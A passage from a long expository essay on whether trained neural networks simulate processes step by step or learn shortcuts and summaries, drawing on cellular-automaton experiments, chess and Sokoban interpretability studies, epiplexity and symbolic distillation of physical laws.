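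Gray tested whether a network can compute a rule it has only partly seen. The training score ignored every prediction for one of the rule's eight entries. That entry still affected the score indirectly, because a wrong colour at one step spoils predictions that do count at the next. Guessing from similar patterns can't help, since changing any one cell of a pattern reverses rule 150's answer. The networks recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the training data. Gray then trained for longer on entries that had initially failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

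Running the rule forward was essential. Gray trained the networks on four consecutive steps, feeding the predicted probabilities back in each time. On a rule with a wider neighbourhood and 8 of its 32 entries hidden, all ten runs succeeded with this method, and none did when the networks trained on single steps. Networks can therefore learn to apply a rule exactly, and can learn parts of it only by simulating its consequences. (What a reader could learn from such a rule is a matter for "What a simulating model does contain: rule, state and method".)

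Wolfram's network had a harder task because it had to fill in dozens of rows of an automaton at once. It got simple stretches right and complicated ones only vaguely right. At the rate Burtsev measured, which may not apply to Wolfram's different design, its 59 layers would be enough for about 22 steps. Wolfram wanted to know whether the network could find shortcuts, and more training helped somewhat before the gains seemed to level off. The result is hard to interpret because a network without a shortcut and a network with too few layers would fail in much the same way. An approximate simulator would also do badly, since one early wrong cell leads to more wrong cells in every later row.

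High accuracy per cell can also hide frequent failures. If Burtsev's model made its errors independently, 96% accuracy per cell would give a fully correct row of 20 cells only 44% of the time. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) therefore counts a rollout as correct only if every cell is right. It uses two-dimensional automata on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black, as in the Game of Life. Guo and Liu held back half of the 262,144 possible rules for testing. Each model saw eight frames and had to predict the next eight, or 512 cells. A standard convolutional network, which processes each patch of the grid in the same way, got 96.3% of the cells right but only 18.9% of the rollouts.

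Small changes to how the models received information about each cell's position or neighbourhood fixed most of the failures. A transformer that received the grid as a single line of cells ran the Game of Life correctly in 39.1% of rollouts, and 95% of its errors were in cells along the border. The same design made no errors when positions were encoded by row and column. Another transformer's score on unseen rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9% once each cell's input included its neighbourhood in the previous frame.

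The most informative case was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a prediction. With the same weights, 42.2% of its rollouts were perfect when it refined all eight frames of the Game of Life together, and 99.9% were perfect when it finished each frame before starting the next. The network had learned a working transition rule, but the usual method of refining all the frames together often produced wrong predictions. Poor output is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no simulator.

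The order made almost no difference for billiard balls, where refining all the frames together gave 99.2% and refining them in order gave 100%. A ball's later position follows from its present position and velocity in one calculation, whereas computing a later state of the Game of Life requires computing each state before it. Guo and Liu also made each frame cover several steps of the rule. With two steps per frame, the ordered method still got 99.1% of rollouts right, but with four it failed on most. The network had eight layers, so this is compatible with Burtsev's two or three layers per step.

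### When training produces a shortcut

Other networks predict a long sequence of steps with far fewer layers than steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states and change state according to each input. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile and a push locks it again. The obvious way to find the turnstile's state after a thousand inputs is to follow them one by one.

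The shortcut is to combine the inputs before considering the state. Each input amounts to a small table that lists the new state for every possible old state. Two neighbouring tables can be merged into one that covers both inputs, whatever state the machine was in. Eight inputs become four merged tables, then two, then one, so they take three rounds, and a thousand inputs take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this procedure for any finite-state machine, with a depth proportional to the logarithm of *T*, the number of inputs. Some machines need even less depth. For example, a single layer can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once and checking whether the total is odd.

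Transformers also learned shallow solutions in training. The authors trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 machines, each receiving 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy, so these networks were not using one layer per step. But their accuracy dropped on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual proportion of 1s. The authors attribute this to the networks counting the 1s and making errors on totals that were rare in training. Recurrent networks, which process the inputs one by one, stayed accurate.

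This result covers every finite-state machine, which technically includes a cellular automaton of fixed width, but such an automaton can have too many states for the construction to be practical. The tables need an entry for every state, and the width of the construction grows with the square of the number of states. A turnstile has two states, a row of 20 cells has about a million, and the 2,001 cells that determine the centre of row 1,000 have 2²⁰⁰¹.

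Looking at one cell at a time does not help much. An automaton applies the same rule at every step, so a network could combine the rule with itself to get a two-step rule, then a four-step rule, and so on. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a cell's colour depends on 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 cells, so the lookup tables for these rules have 8, 32, 512, 131,072 and about 8.6 billion entries. Ten doublings would give a rule that covers more than a thousand steps, but no network could store its table.

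A network doesn't have to simulate some automata step by step, because their tables have a simple structure. Under rule 150, a cell's colour after two steps depends on whether an odd number of three cells were black: the cell itself and the cells two places to either side. The cells one place away contribute twice each, so they cancel. The same cancellation happens at every doubling, so after 512 steps only the cell itself and the cells 512 places away matter. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six layers can advance any starting row by 1,000 steps. Nobody knows of a similar simplification for rule 30.

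A network can start by simulating and later do something else. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers to report a machine's final state after 15, 20 or 25 steps. Most of the machines were counters that add up numbers and start again from zero after reaching a limit. The networks failed when trained only on the final state, but succeeded when trained to write out every intermediate state. The researchers then removed the written states a few at a time during further training. Many of the networks learned to give the final state directly with over 95% accuracy, as did some with a single layer.

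With the total number of parameters held roughly fixed, making a network wider helped more than making it deeper, and 25-layer networks, which had a layer for each of the 25 steps, did poorly. The authors take this as support for the idea that the computation spreads across the width of the network rather than running one step per layer. Once the networks stopped writing out their steps, they became much less reliable on unusual inputs.

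### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

The automaton experiments mostly infer what a network does from what it can and can't predict. Researchers who study game-playing networks have looked inside them for multi-step computations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible moves. They studied the network without the search. It chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a separate sequence position, so they could see which squares mattered at which layer.

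The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of the first. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the third move's landing square in layer 10 typically lowered the log odds of the right move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. The most influential of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect.

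They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

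This is strong evidence that the network takes later moves into account, but not that it computes the successive boards. The square of the third move matters most in the middle layers and the square of the first move in the late ones, so some information flows from later moves back to the first. Jenner and colleagues say they cannot describe the algorithm precisely, and they tested only one line of play per position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this varied widely between positions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced features through a newer Leela network and found that it evaluates candidate moves along largely parallel pathways.

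Even if a researcher finds a look-ahead computation that works, it may not determine the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these positions and found the same signs of look-ahead as in puzzles that the network solves. When they pushed the activations away from the late layers' preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these positions.

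In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. For each square, probes could recover the direction in which the network would later push a box off it. Together these directions formed routes from boxes to targets.

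The researchers then built levels with a short path and a long one, and changed the network's activations to encode a plan to take the long path. When the plan was for the player's own path, the network took the long one 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they changed. When the plan was for a box's path, it did so 56% to 81% of the time. Changes of a similar size in random directions worked about 30% of the time for the player and 4% to 32% of the time for a box. The network's plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

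These plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network and found weights that encode how each action changes a position. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it, erasing its last few steps and letting another route take over. So the network contains part of the game's transition rule, but uses it to search for a path rather than play out the game in order. Successive steps of computation in a network need not correspond to successive states of the world.

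### Testing a network for simulation

Suppose a network receives a starting row of an automaton and returns row 8, and a researcher wants to know whether it computes rows 1 to 7 on the way. The researcher can start by probing for each of those rows at each layer. In a simulator, row 1 should become recoverable first, then row 2, and so on. The order matters because the rows could also be recoverable for other reasons. For example, Liu and colleagues trained networks to output every intermediate state, so all the states would be recoverable from the last layer even if the networks had taken a shortcut.

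Probes can find a row that the network never computed. Four units are enough to apply rule 30, so even a small probe with access to a cell's neighbourhood could work out the next row by itself. As a control, researchers can train the same probe on something that can't already contain the answer, as Jenner and colleagues did with a random network and Bush and colleagues did with the raw picture of the board. Probes can also miss a row if the network encodes it in a way that a simple probe can't learn.

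Interventions test whether the network uses what the probe found. If the researcher flips one cell in the network's encoding of row 5, the final answer should change to whatever the rule produces from the altered row. The change can reach at most three cells to either side by row 8, and the rule determines exactly which of those seven cells should differ. A network is unlikely to match that prediction by accident. A vaguer test, such as whether the output changes at all, is much easier to pass. Bush and colleagues' random changes sometimes had the intended effect, so any success rate should be compared with the rate for random changes. A network that does use the encoding may still fail the test, either because it keeps a second copy of the row or because the altered activations are so unlike normal ones that later layers stop working properly.

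Another approach is to train networks of several depths and record how many layers each horizon requires. Steady growth, like Burtsev's 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers, suggests simulation. Logarithmic growth suggests a shortcut like the merged tables, and no growth suggests a formula. But this measures what the networks learned, which may be less than what their layers can compute. Tsilivis and colleagues' four-layer networks failed when trained only on final states, yet networks of the same size succeeded after training with written steps. A researcher who had trained only on final states would have concluded that the task needed more depth. Width can cause the opposite error, because a wide layer may take several steps at once and make a simulator look like a shortcut.

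Run time is uninformative when the designers have fixed it, as in a weather network that always advances six hours per pass. The researcher can instead make each pass cover more time, as Guo and Liu did, and see whether accuracy collapses. If it does, the network probably depends on the intermediate states. But in a chaotic system every method loses accuracy as the forecast gets longer, so the researcher has to compare one long pass with several short ones over the same period. With a recurrent network, the researcher can also allow more rounds before the answer. Improvement shows that the network can use the extra rounds, but it may not be using them to simulate, since the Sokoban network also improved and it was searching for routes.

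Unusual inputs can help distinguish the remaining possibilities, since shortcuts tend to fail on them while a correct transition rule works everywhere. But here too a simulator can fail for an unrelated reason, as happened with the transformer whose errors clustered along the border of the grid.

Probing and intervention are easiest when the researcher already knows the system's states and rule, as with an automaton. Probing requires a guess about which intermediate states to look for, and predicting the effect of an intervention requires a rule to run forward from the altered state. A network that predicts how proteins fold might pass through physical intermediate shapes, through some cruder sequence of its own, or through nothing that corresponds to folding. A researcher who probes only for the physical shapes could not distinguish the last two. The tests based on depth, run time and unusual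 inputs don't require knowing the states or rule, but they can only suggest that a network is simulating, not reveal which states it passes through.

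## How computing power decides between simulating and abstracting

Some of the networks in the last section stepped through a process and others learned a shortcut, and both kinds could be accurate. Which method a network learns may depend on how much detail it has the computing power to track. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a version of this explanation in the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. A physics model that tracks every molecule from one moment to the next needs no abstractions. Real systems have nowhere near enough computing power for that, so to predict anything far away, they have to keep the few details that still matter there and drop the rest. Wentworth therefore expected strong predictors to rely on summaries, such as the concept of a tree, for the foreseeable future.

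If models summarise only because their computing power is limited, then later models with more computing power should summarise less, and people should learn less from inspecting them.

### Structure, as seen on a budget

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turn this trade-off into a definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset using as few bits as possible. They can first send a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual one. A dataset with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A longer program is worth sending if the encoding shrinks by more bits than the program grows.

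Kolmogorov complexity lets the program run for as long as it likes. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that finish within a time limit *T*, and among those they choose the one with the shortest total description:

```
P*      =  the program P, running within time T, that minimises
           |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

S_T(X)  =  |P*|                  epiplexity
H_T(X)  =  E[log2 1/P*(X)]       time-bounded entropy
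```

Here *X* is the dataset, |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the datasets the source might produce. Epiplexity is the amount of structure an observer with this much time can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

A record of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. Endless stripes have little of either. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string. Its code may be only a few lines, and an observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possibility. An observer limited to polynomial time does not have time to work back to the seed, and Finzi and colleagues prove that for such an observer, nearly every bit of the output counts as random and the epiplexity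 stays close to a constant.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate both quantities by training transformers. Counting the bits in a network's weights would exaggerate how much it had learned. Their quicker method uses the training curve instead. It adds up how much worse the network predicted each new batch during training than the finished network would have. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 cells, with losses of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per cell. Compared with the final 0.2, the excess is 800 + 400 + 100 + 0 = 1,300 bits, which is the estimated epiplexity. Data with nothing to learn gives a flat curve, and simple data gives one that drops at once, so both score low.

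That method is partly heuristic. A more rigorous one trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. It is typically two to ten times slower and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. Both methods involve training networks of many sizes, counting the operations needed to train each one and run it on the test data, and keeping the shortest total description at each compute budget.

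### Eight bits of rule, and a longer list of what it produces

The rule 54 automaton shows how an observer with less time can need a longer program. Under this rule, a cell changes colour if at least one of its neighbours is black, and otherwise stays the same. The rule table takes 8 bits. One common background consists of single black cells separated by three white ones. After one step it becomes groups of three black cells, after two it is single black cells again, shifted two places, and after four it returns to its original state.

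Now suppose that the left half of a row consists of single black cells and the right half of groups of three, and that both patterns continue indefinitely:

```
row 0    1000100010111011101110
row 1    1101110111000100010001
row 2    0010001000101110111011
row 3    0111011101110001000100
row 4    1000100010001011101110
```

The join between the two halves appears as 10111 in rows 0, 2 and 4, shifted two cells right each time, so it travels one cell per step. Its mirror image travels left at the same speed. When the two meet, they leave two black cells separated by one white cell. This pair repeats a four-step cycle and never moves.

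Someone who knows this can skip most of the computation. If the nearest single black cells on either side of the groups of three are 1,002 cells apart, the gap shrinks by two cells per step, so after 500 steps they are two cells apart and movement stops. Row 1,000 is the same as row 500 because the number of steps between them, 500, is a multiple of four. Simulating the cells in between for the first 500 steps would take about half a million updates.

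However, the knowledge takes more bits to store than the rule. A crude catalogue might use ten bits to record the cells that identify a structure, four for how far it moves and four for how many steps that takes. At 18 bits each, the two moving structures and the stationary one need 54 bits. Recording the collision (which structures meet, what results and where) takes another ten, for a total of 64. A fuller catalogue would also need a second stationary structure, with two white cells in the gap, and the results of every other collision.

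Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 rows of 64 cells, and the missing entries leave the catalogue unable to account for ten bits per row. Ignoring the code needed to apply the table or the catalogue, the three possible descriptions are:

| Method | Program, bits | Unexplained data, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every cell | 0 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Use the catalogue | 64 | 10,000 | 10,064 |
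| Run the rule | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With enough time, the best program is the rule, and the epiplexity is 8 bits. If the time limit is too short to run the rule, the best program is the catalogue, and the epiplexity rises to 64 bits.

Finzi and colleagues make the same point about the Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computing power just runs the rule, while one with less has to learn which kinds of object appear (blocks, oscillators, gliders, guns), how fast they travel and what happens when they collide. The researchers expect the list of things worth learning to keep growing with the size of the board, though they have not proved it.

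### When a network can afford to run the rule

Finzi and colleagues first compared three elementary cellular automata. They trained transformers with one to nine layers to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. For rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, so the data contained little structure and little randomness. For rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. For rule 30, they made no progress, so the data were indistinguishable from random for these networks.

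The networks trained on rule 30 could not run the rule for 48 steps, and they did not learn a summary either. This result is a problem for the claim that limited capacity forces a learner to summarise. Limited capacity leads to abstraction only if the domain has patterns that take less computation to use than the full simulation.

A second experiment tested what happens as computing power grows. Networks had to predict the row rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some had to produce this final row directly. Others also had to write out intermediate rows and could use each one to compute the next. The researchers call each stage a loop. They tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 loops, with networks 16 to 128 units wide and 1 to 32 layers deep. With 16 loops, each stage covered four steps of the rule.

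With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shortest total description, and both their accuracy and their measured epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain threshold, the 16-loop networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. So measured structure did fall once there was enough computing power to run the rule. Finzi and colleagues mark that threshold on a graph but give no figure for it in the text. By their method of counting, a 16-loop network needs 8.5 times as many operations as a direct network of the same size, because it processes 64 cells of input and 1,024 of output, rather than 64 of each. Networks with 2, 4 or 8 loops had no advantage at any level of computing power, probably because each stage was still hard and the extra rows required more computation.

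The researchers interpret the results to mean that the direct networks learned moving structures and their collisions, while the looped ones learned the rule. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the description lengths and did not look for either inside the networks. A network can also do part of the direct task without knowing about moving structures. The background and the stationary pairs repeat every four steps, and 64 is a multiple of four, so a network can copy the starting row wherever nothing has passed through.

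The experiment also doesn't show a single network switching from abstraction to simulation as it grows. The looped networks simulated because their training data included the intermediate rows. No direct network of any size tested is reported to have found the brute-force method by itself.

The direct networks also had enough arithmetic to run the simulation. The smallest, with one layer 16 units wide, has about 3,000 weights by the usual estimate, not counting those that encode its input. At two operations per weight for each of 128 cells, it performs nearly 800,000 operations per example. Simulating the row exactly takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 cell updates. A short hand-written program could therefore run the rule on even the smallest budget in the experiment, and that program would count under the formal definition. The direct networks lacked either enough successive layers or a training process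 that could find the simulation. *Exploring Model Depth and Data Complexity Through the Lens of Cellular Automata* similarly found that, with the number of parameters fixed, deeper networks did better and complex rules required more depth.

The extra structure measured at low budgets is thus a property of trained transformers, and other programs with the same budget could work without it. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture as a source of error, though they expect such errors to be small in most cases. They also mention that the definition could be restricted to models a given training procedure can reach, which would suit this experiment better. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) draws a similar distinction, treating epiplexity as a measure of the structure available in principle, regardless of how the learning is done.

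### Whether the extra structure is useful elsewhere

AlphaZero, the chess program whose concepts grandmasters learned, is the clearest real example of a model that developed structure because brute force takes too much computation. A short program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation and assuming that both sides choose the best move, but nobody can run it on a full game. Finzi and colleagues point out that a few hundred bytes are enough to encode the rules of chess, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited computing power, AlphaZero would not have needed the concepts that the grandmasters studied.

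There is also some evidence that high epiplexity helps other systems. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either with the moves first and the final board second, or the other way round. Working out moves from a final board is harder, and the networks that had to do it learned more structure by the researchers' measure. After further training on new tasks, they were about as good as the other networks at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained on more complex automaton rules did better on later reasoning tasks. In both studies, knowledge transferred between tasks within a network. Neither tested whether a person could extract that knowledge, and epiplexity counts bits of structure whether or not anyone can understand them.

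Prior knowledge also affects how much is left to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that a learner who receives a simulator's source code may have almost no structure left to find in its output. This should depend on whether the learner has enough computing power to run the code. A person who knows rule 54's table but can do only a few hundred updates by hand would still benefit from the catalogue.

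### Extending the result to real data

Finzi and colleagues describe the drop in structure for rule 54 as an uncommon case, because a very short exact program exists and a modest network can run it. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure. They derive a rate from published scaling laws, which describe how language models' errors fall as the models and their training data grow. When computing power is the main constraint, epiplexity grows roughly as *T* to the power 0.19, so ten times the computing power gives about 1.5 times the structure. This calculation relies on curves fitted to existing models, and its formula cannot represent a sudden switch to brute force.

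They concede that much simpler programs might model natural data if they could simulate the underlying physics, but they think this would take more computation than any physically possible observer could have. A rough calculation supports this. One of their estimates assumes 10²⁵ operations, about as many as it took to train Llama 3 70B, a 2024 language model. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if updating a molecule took only one operation, 10²⁵ operations would update the whole litre only 400 times, which would simulate well under a millionth of a second.

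Extra computing power is more likely to let a model simulate at a finer level. A weather model with more computing power can use smaller grid boxes, but each box still summarises an enormous number of molecules. The worry about future models is therefore more serious for domains whose exact rules take little computing power to run, such as automata and some computer programs, than for weather or biology.

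### Starting conditions that nobody has measured

Detailed simulation also requires a detailed starting state, which Wentworth's essay emphasises as much as capacity. A butterfly's wings may change a hurricane's path, but tracking one butterfly doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know what all the others are doing. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* applies the idea to a box of gas. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about the molecules, until only information about quantities that stay fixed, such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, helps with long-term prediction. Another online essay, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, concludes that even a superintelligence would predict the gas's behaviour much as a human scientist does.

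Finzi and colleagues tested a case like this with the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system whose states trace out a butterfly shape. Small errors grow about 2.7-fold in each Lyapunov time, the system's natural unit of time, which destroys 1.44 bits of information about the starting state. The researchers gave a language model each starting coordinate to ten bits, enough to last about seven Lyapunov times, and had it predict the state after thirty. The model did almost exactly as well as one that received no starting state. Both had learned how often the system visits each part of the butterfly. More computing power would not have helped either model predict the actual path, because that would have required starting coordinates with more than 40 additional bits of precision.

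In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, the AI researcher Nate Soares describes a wide range between the best summary of a gas and a perfect simulation, where extra knowledge and computing power improve the prediction very little. Soares liked the general idea but not the mathematics meant to extend it to everyday concepts. A related theorem of Wentworth's applies only to infinitely many variables, and Soares could not find a version that worked for finitely many. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard that would be. The claims about the gas and the Lorenz system are therefore much better supported than the claim that noise forces every capable predictor to use the same everyday concepts.

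Noise doesn't rule out simulation. A model with plenty of computing power could run the Lorenz equations from thousands of possible starting points and count where the runs ended up, much as weather services do with ensemble forecasts. It would arrive at the same probabilities as a model that had memorised the butterfly-shaped attractor, while containing little more than the equations. Uncertainty about the starting point removes the benefit of simulating one exact history, but a model with enough computing power to sample many histories doesn't need to store a summary.

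Sampling works when a rough distribution is enough, but recovering particular hidden facts can take far more computing power. In another of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, a network had to predict a 32-cell row four steps ahead under rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. It predicted the row one cell at a time and could use the correct earlier cells as clues to the hidden ones. The computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network ran the rule on every possible starting row and eliminated those that conflicted with the clues. Five hidden cells allow 32 possibilities, and fifty would allow about 10¹⁵. Measured epiplexity also rose, because the network had to learn a method of inference that wasn't needed to generate the data.

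### What training finds first

A network with enough computing power to run a simulation still has to learn it during training. A partial catalogue is already useful, since recognising one moving structure improves some predictions. A partly correct transition rule may be almost useless after 64 steps, because its errors spread. Since training reduces a network's errors in small steps, it could plausibly settle on a catalogue even where the rule would be shorter and the network could run it. Tsilivis and colleagues' transformers, which needed training on the intermediate states, fit this account.

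No experiment has yet shown that a network with enough computing power to simulate a system will keep using a good summary of it as that power grows. The rule 54 results come closest, but the direct networks in them may simply have had too few layers.

Real training data often includes the intermediate states. Weather records and videos are sequences, so a model trained to predict the next entry can learn from every stage of the process, as the looped networks could. Such a model can learn to simulate without having to discover that approach on its own, but only at the level of detail in its data. A weather network, for example, would step through average temperatures and winds on a grid.

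## What a simulating model does contain: rule, state and method

According to step 4 of the argument, a simulation holds a transition rule and the states it produces, but not a summary. The stepping predictor for the falling stone contained a rule (gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the speed every second), a state (the current height and speed) and a method (update both every hundredth of a second). A neural network that simulates needs the same three things. Its weights hold the rule and the method, and its activations hold the state.

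Whether any of this is new depends on the reader. A physicist who finds 9.8 in the stone predictor learns nothing, but someone who had only seen films of falling stones would learn how strong gravity is and could also use the number for pendulums and cannonballs. So the claim that there is nothing to extract is partly a claim about what people already know.

### Reading rule 30 out of a network

Suppose a network takes a row of cells and returns the next row, and a researcher wants to recover the rule it follows. The simplest way is to run the network on chosen rows. The researcher first flips one input cell at a time and notes which output cells change. This takes several rows because a flip may change the output in some rows and not in others. Under rule 30, flipping a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next value, but flipping its right neighbour does so only if the cell itself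 is white. The researcher eventually finds that only three input cells affect each output cell, so the rule must be a table with eight entries.

One more row is enough to fill in the table, because the ten cells 0001011100 contain each three-cell pattern exactly once:

```
row given       0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0
row returned    . 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 .
```

The second cell has the pattern 000 and comes back as 0, the third has 001 and comes back as 1, and so on. The dots mark the end cells, whose colour depends on what lies beyond the row. The eight answers, listed from pattern 111 down to 000, are 00011110, which is the table for rule 30.

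A network that returns only row 8 is harder to read, since the rows in between exist only in its activations, if anywhere. A probe could look for row 1, but training it requires examples of row 1, and anyone who has those can read the rule from them directly. For an elementary automaton, we can instead run all 256 rules for eight steps and see which one matches, but physical laws don't come with such a short list of candidates.

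Gray extracted a rule as a formula instead of a table by fitting two networks trained on rule 150 with a sum of eight terms: a constant, the three cells' values, the product of each pair, and the product of all three. The products had large coefficients, so the networks were not just adding up the separate effects of the cells. The fit was perfect, but this is less informative because eight adjustable terms can reproduce any eight-entry table. The formula for rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* − *qr* − 2*pq* − 2*pr* + 2*pqr*, which contains the same information as the table.

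A researcher who can watch an automaton doesn't need a network to find its rule. Burtsev estimated that for a rule with 32 entries and rows of 20 cells, every entry should have appeared after about six and a half rows. A network is more useful when the data have gaps. When Gray hid one entry of rule 30 at a time from the training score, the networks recovered two of the entries in all ten runs. However, Gray showed that for rule 150, ordinary algebra can recover the missing entry from two consecutive steps, and some of the networks trained on that rule settled on an alternative rule. Because a table extracted from a network describes the network, the researcher still has to check it against the real system.

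With the table, the researcher still needs about a million cell updates to compute row 1,000 from a single black cell, as many as the network would need. Each update takes far less work, since the table needs one lookup per cell and a network of the size Gray used needs about 65,000 multiplications. The table might satisfy a literal reading of the definition of transferable insight, because it predicts new cases with much less work than running the model. But the saving is the same factor at every row. Row 2,000 still takes four times as much work as row 1,000, and the researcher can learn nothing about either row from the table until they have computed it.

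### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Most physical systems have continuous quantities, so there is no finite table to fill in. Researchers can use symbolic regression instead, in which a program assembles variables, constants and operations into candidate formulas and keeps the ones that fit well for their length. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the search impractical for large datasets. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, applied it to the components of a trained network, a technique now called symbolic distillation. For a set of interacting particles, it works as follows:

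1. Build a network whose parts match the expected structure of the problem. One small network looks at a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The model adds up the messages that reach each particle, and another small network converts the total into an acceleration.
2. Train the whole model to predict accelerations, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary message numbers towards zero.
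3. Record what goes into the message network and what comes out, and search for a short formula that does the same.
4. Replace the message network with the formula and readjust its constants on the original data.

Splitting the problem makes the search feasible. If two components each have a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to try when searching for both together, but only two billion formulas to try when searching for each separately.

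The messages don't have to be forces, but they often turned out to be. For particles that attract each other by an inverse-square law in two dimensions, the true forces explained 99% of the variation in the main message numbers when the researchers applied the penalty. Without the penalty, when the information could spread across 100 numbers per message, they explained 0.4%. For electrically charged particles, the penalty failed, but limiting each message to two numbers worked. A network can therefore have a rule in its weights and use it to predict motion, even when the rule is nearly impossible to distil from the network.

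In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the technique to the real solar system. They trained a similar network on the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals over 30 years. The symbolic search then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the part of the network that computed the interactions. The best formula had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. It also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose errors became visible after several months.

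Lemos and colleagues built a lot of physics into the network beforehand and left one function for it to learn. The network divided the total force on each body by a number that played the role of its mass, following Newton's second law, and made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, following the third. It also worked in spherical coordinates and logarithms, which suit a force that depends on distance. They say that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions.

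Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, left a harder blank. Three neutral atoms exert a weak force on each other that is not the sum of forces between pairs. It pushes compact triangles apart and pulls elongated ones together. The network learned the energy of this interaction from accelerations alone, and a symbolic search with no assumed form recovered the textbook expression:

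```
V  =  ν (1 + 3 cos θ1 cos θ2 cos θ3) / (r12 r23 r31)³
```

Here *r* stands for the sides of the triangle, θ for its angles, and ν for the strength of the interaction. The network's inputs were the three sides and the cosines of the three angles. These same quantities appear in the formula, so the choice of inputs already provided part of the answer.

When the researchers added the much stronger force between pairs of atoms, the network could recover the three-body term only if they made that term unrealistically strong. At the strength found in a real noble gas, the term was smaller than the network's errors on the pair force. Giving the network the exact pair force solved the problem. Extraction is limited in general because a law whose effects are smaller than the model's prediction error may not be in the model at all.

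Readers can also easily mistake a check of the search program for a discovery. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes a search that recovered the formula for a system's energy, but the program's target was the known energy and its candidate terms included the correct ones. The paper warns against treating this as unsupervised discovery.

### Hidden facts about one case

A simulator also needs a state to start from, and observations often omit part of it. When Finzi and colleagues hid up to five starting cells of rule 30, a network could predict well only by working out what the hidden cells might be. A researcher can read such an estimate with a probe if the true values are available for some training cases, as they are in simulated data.

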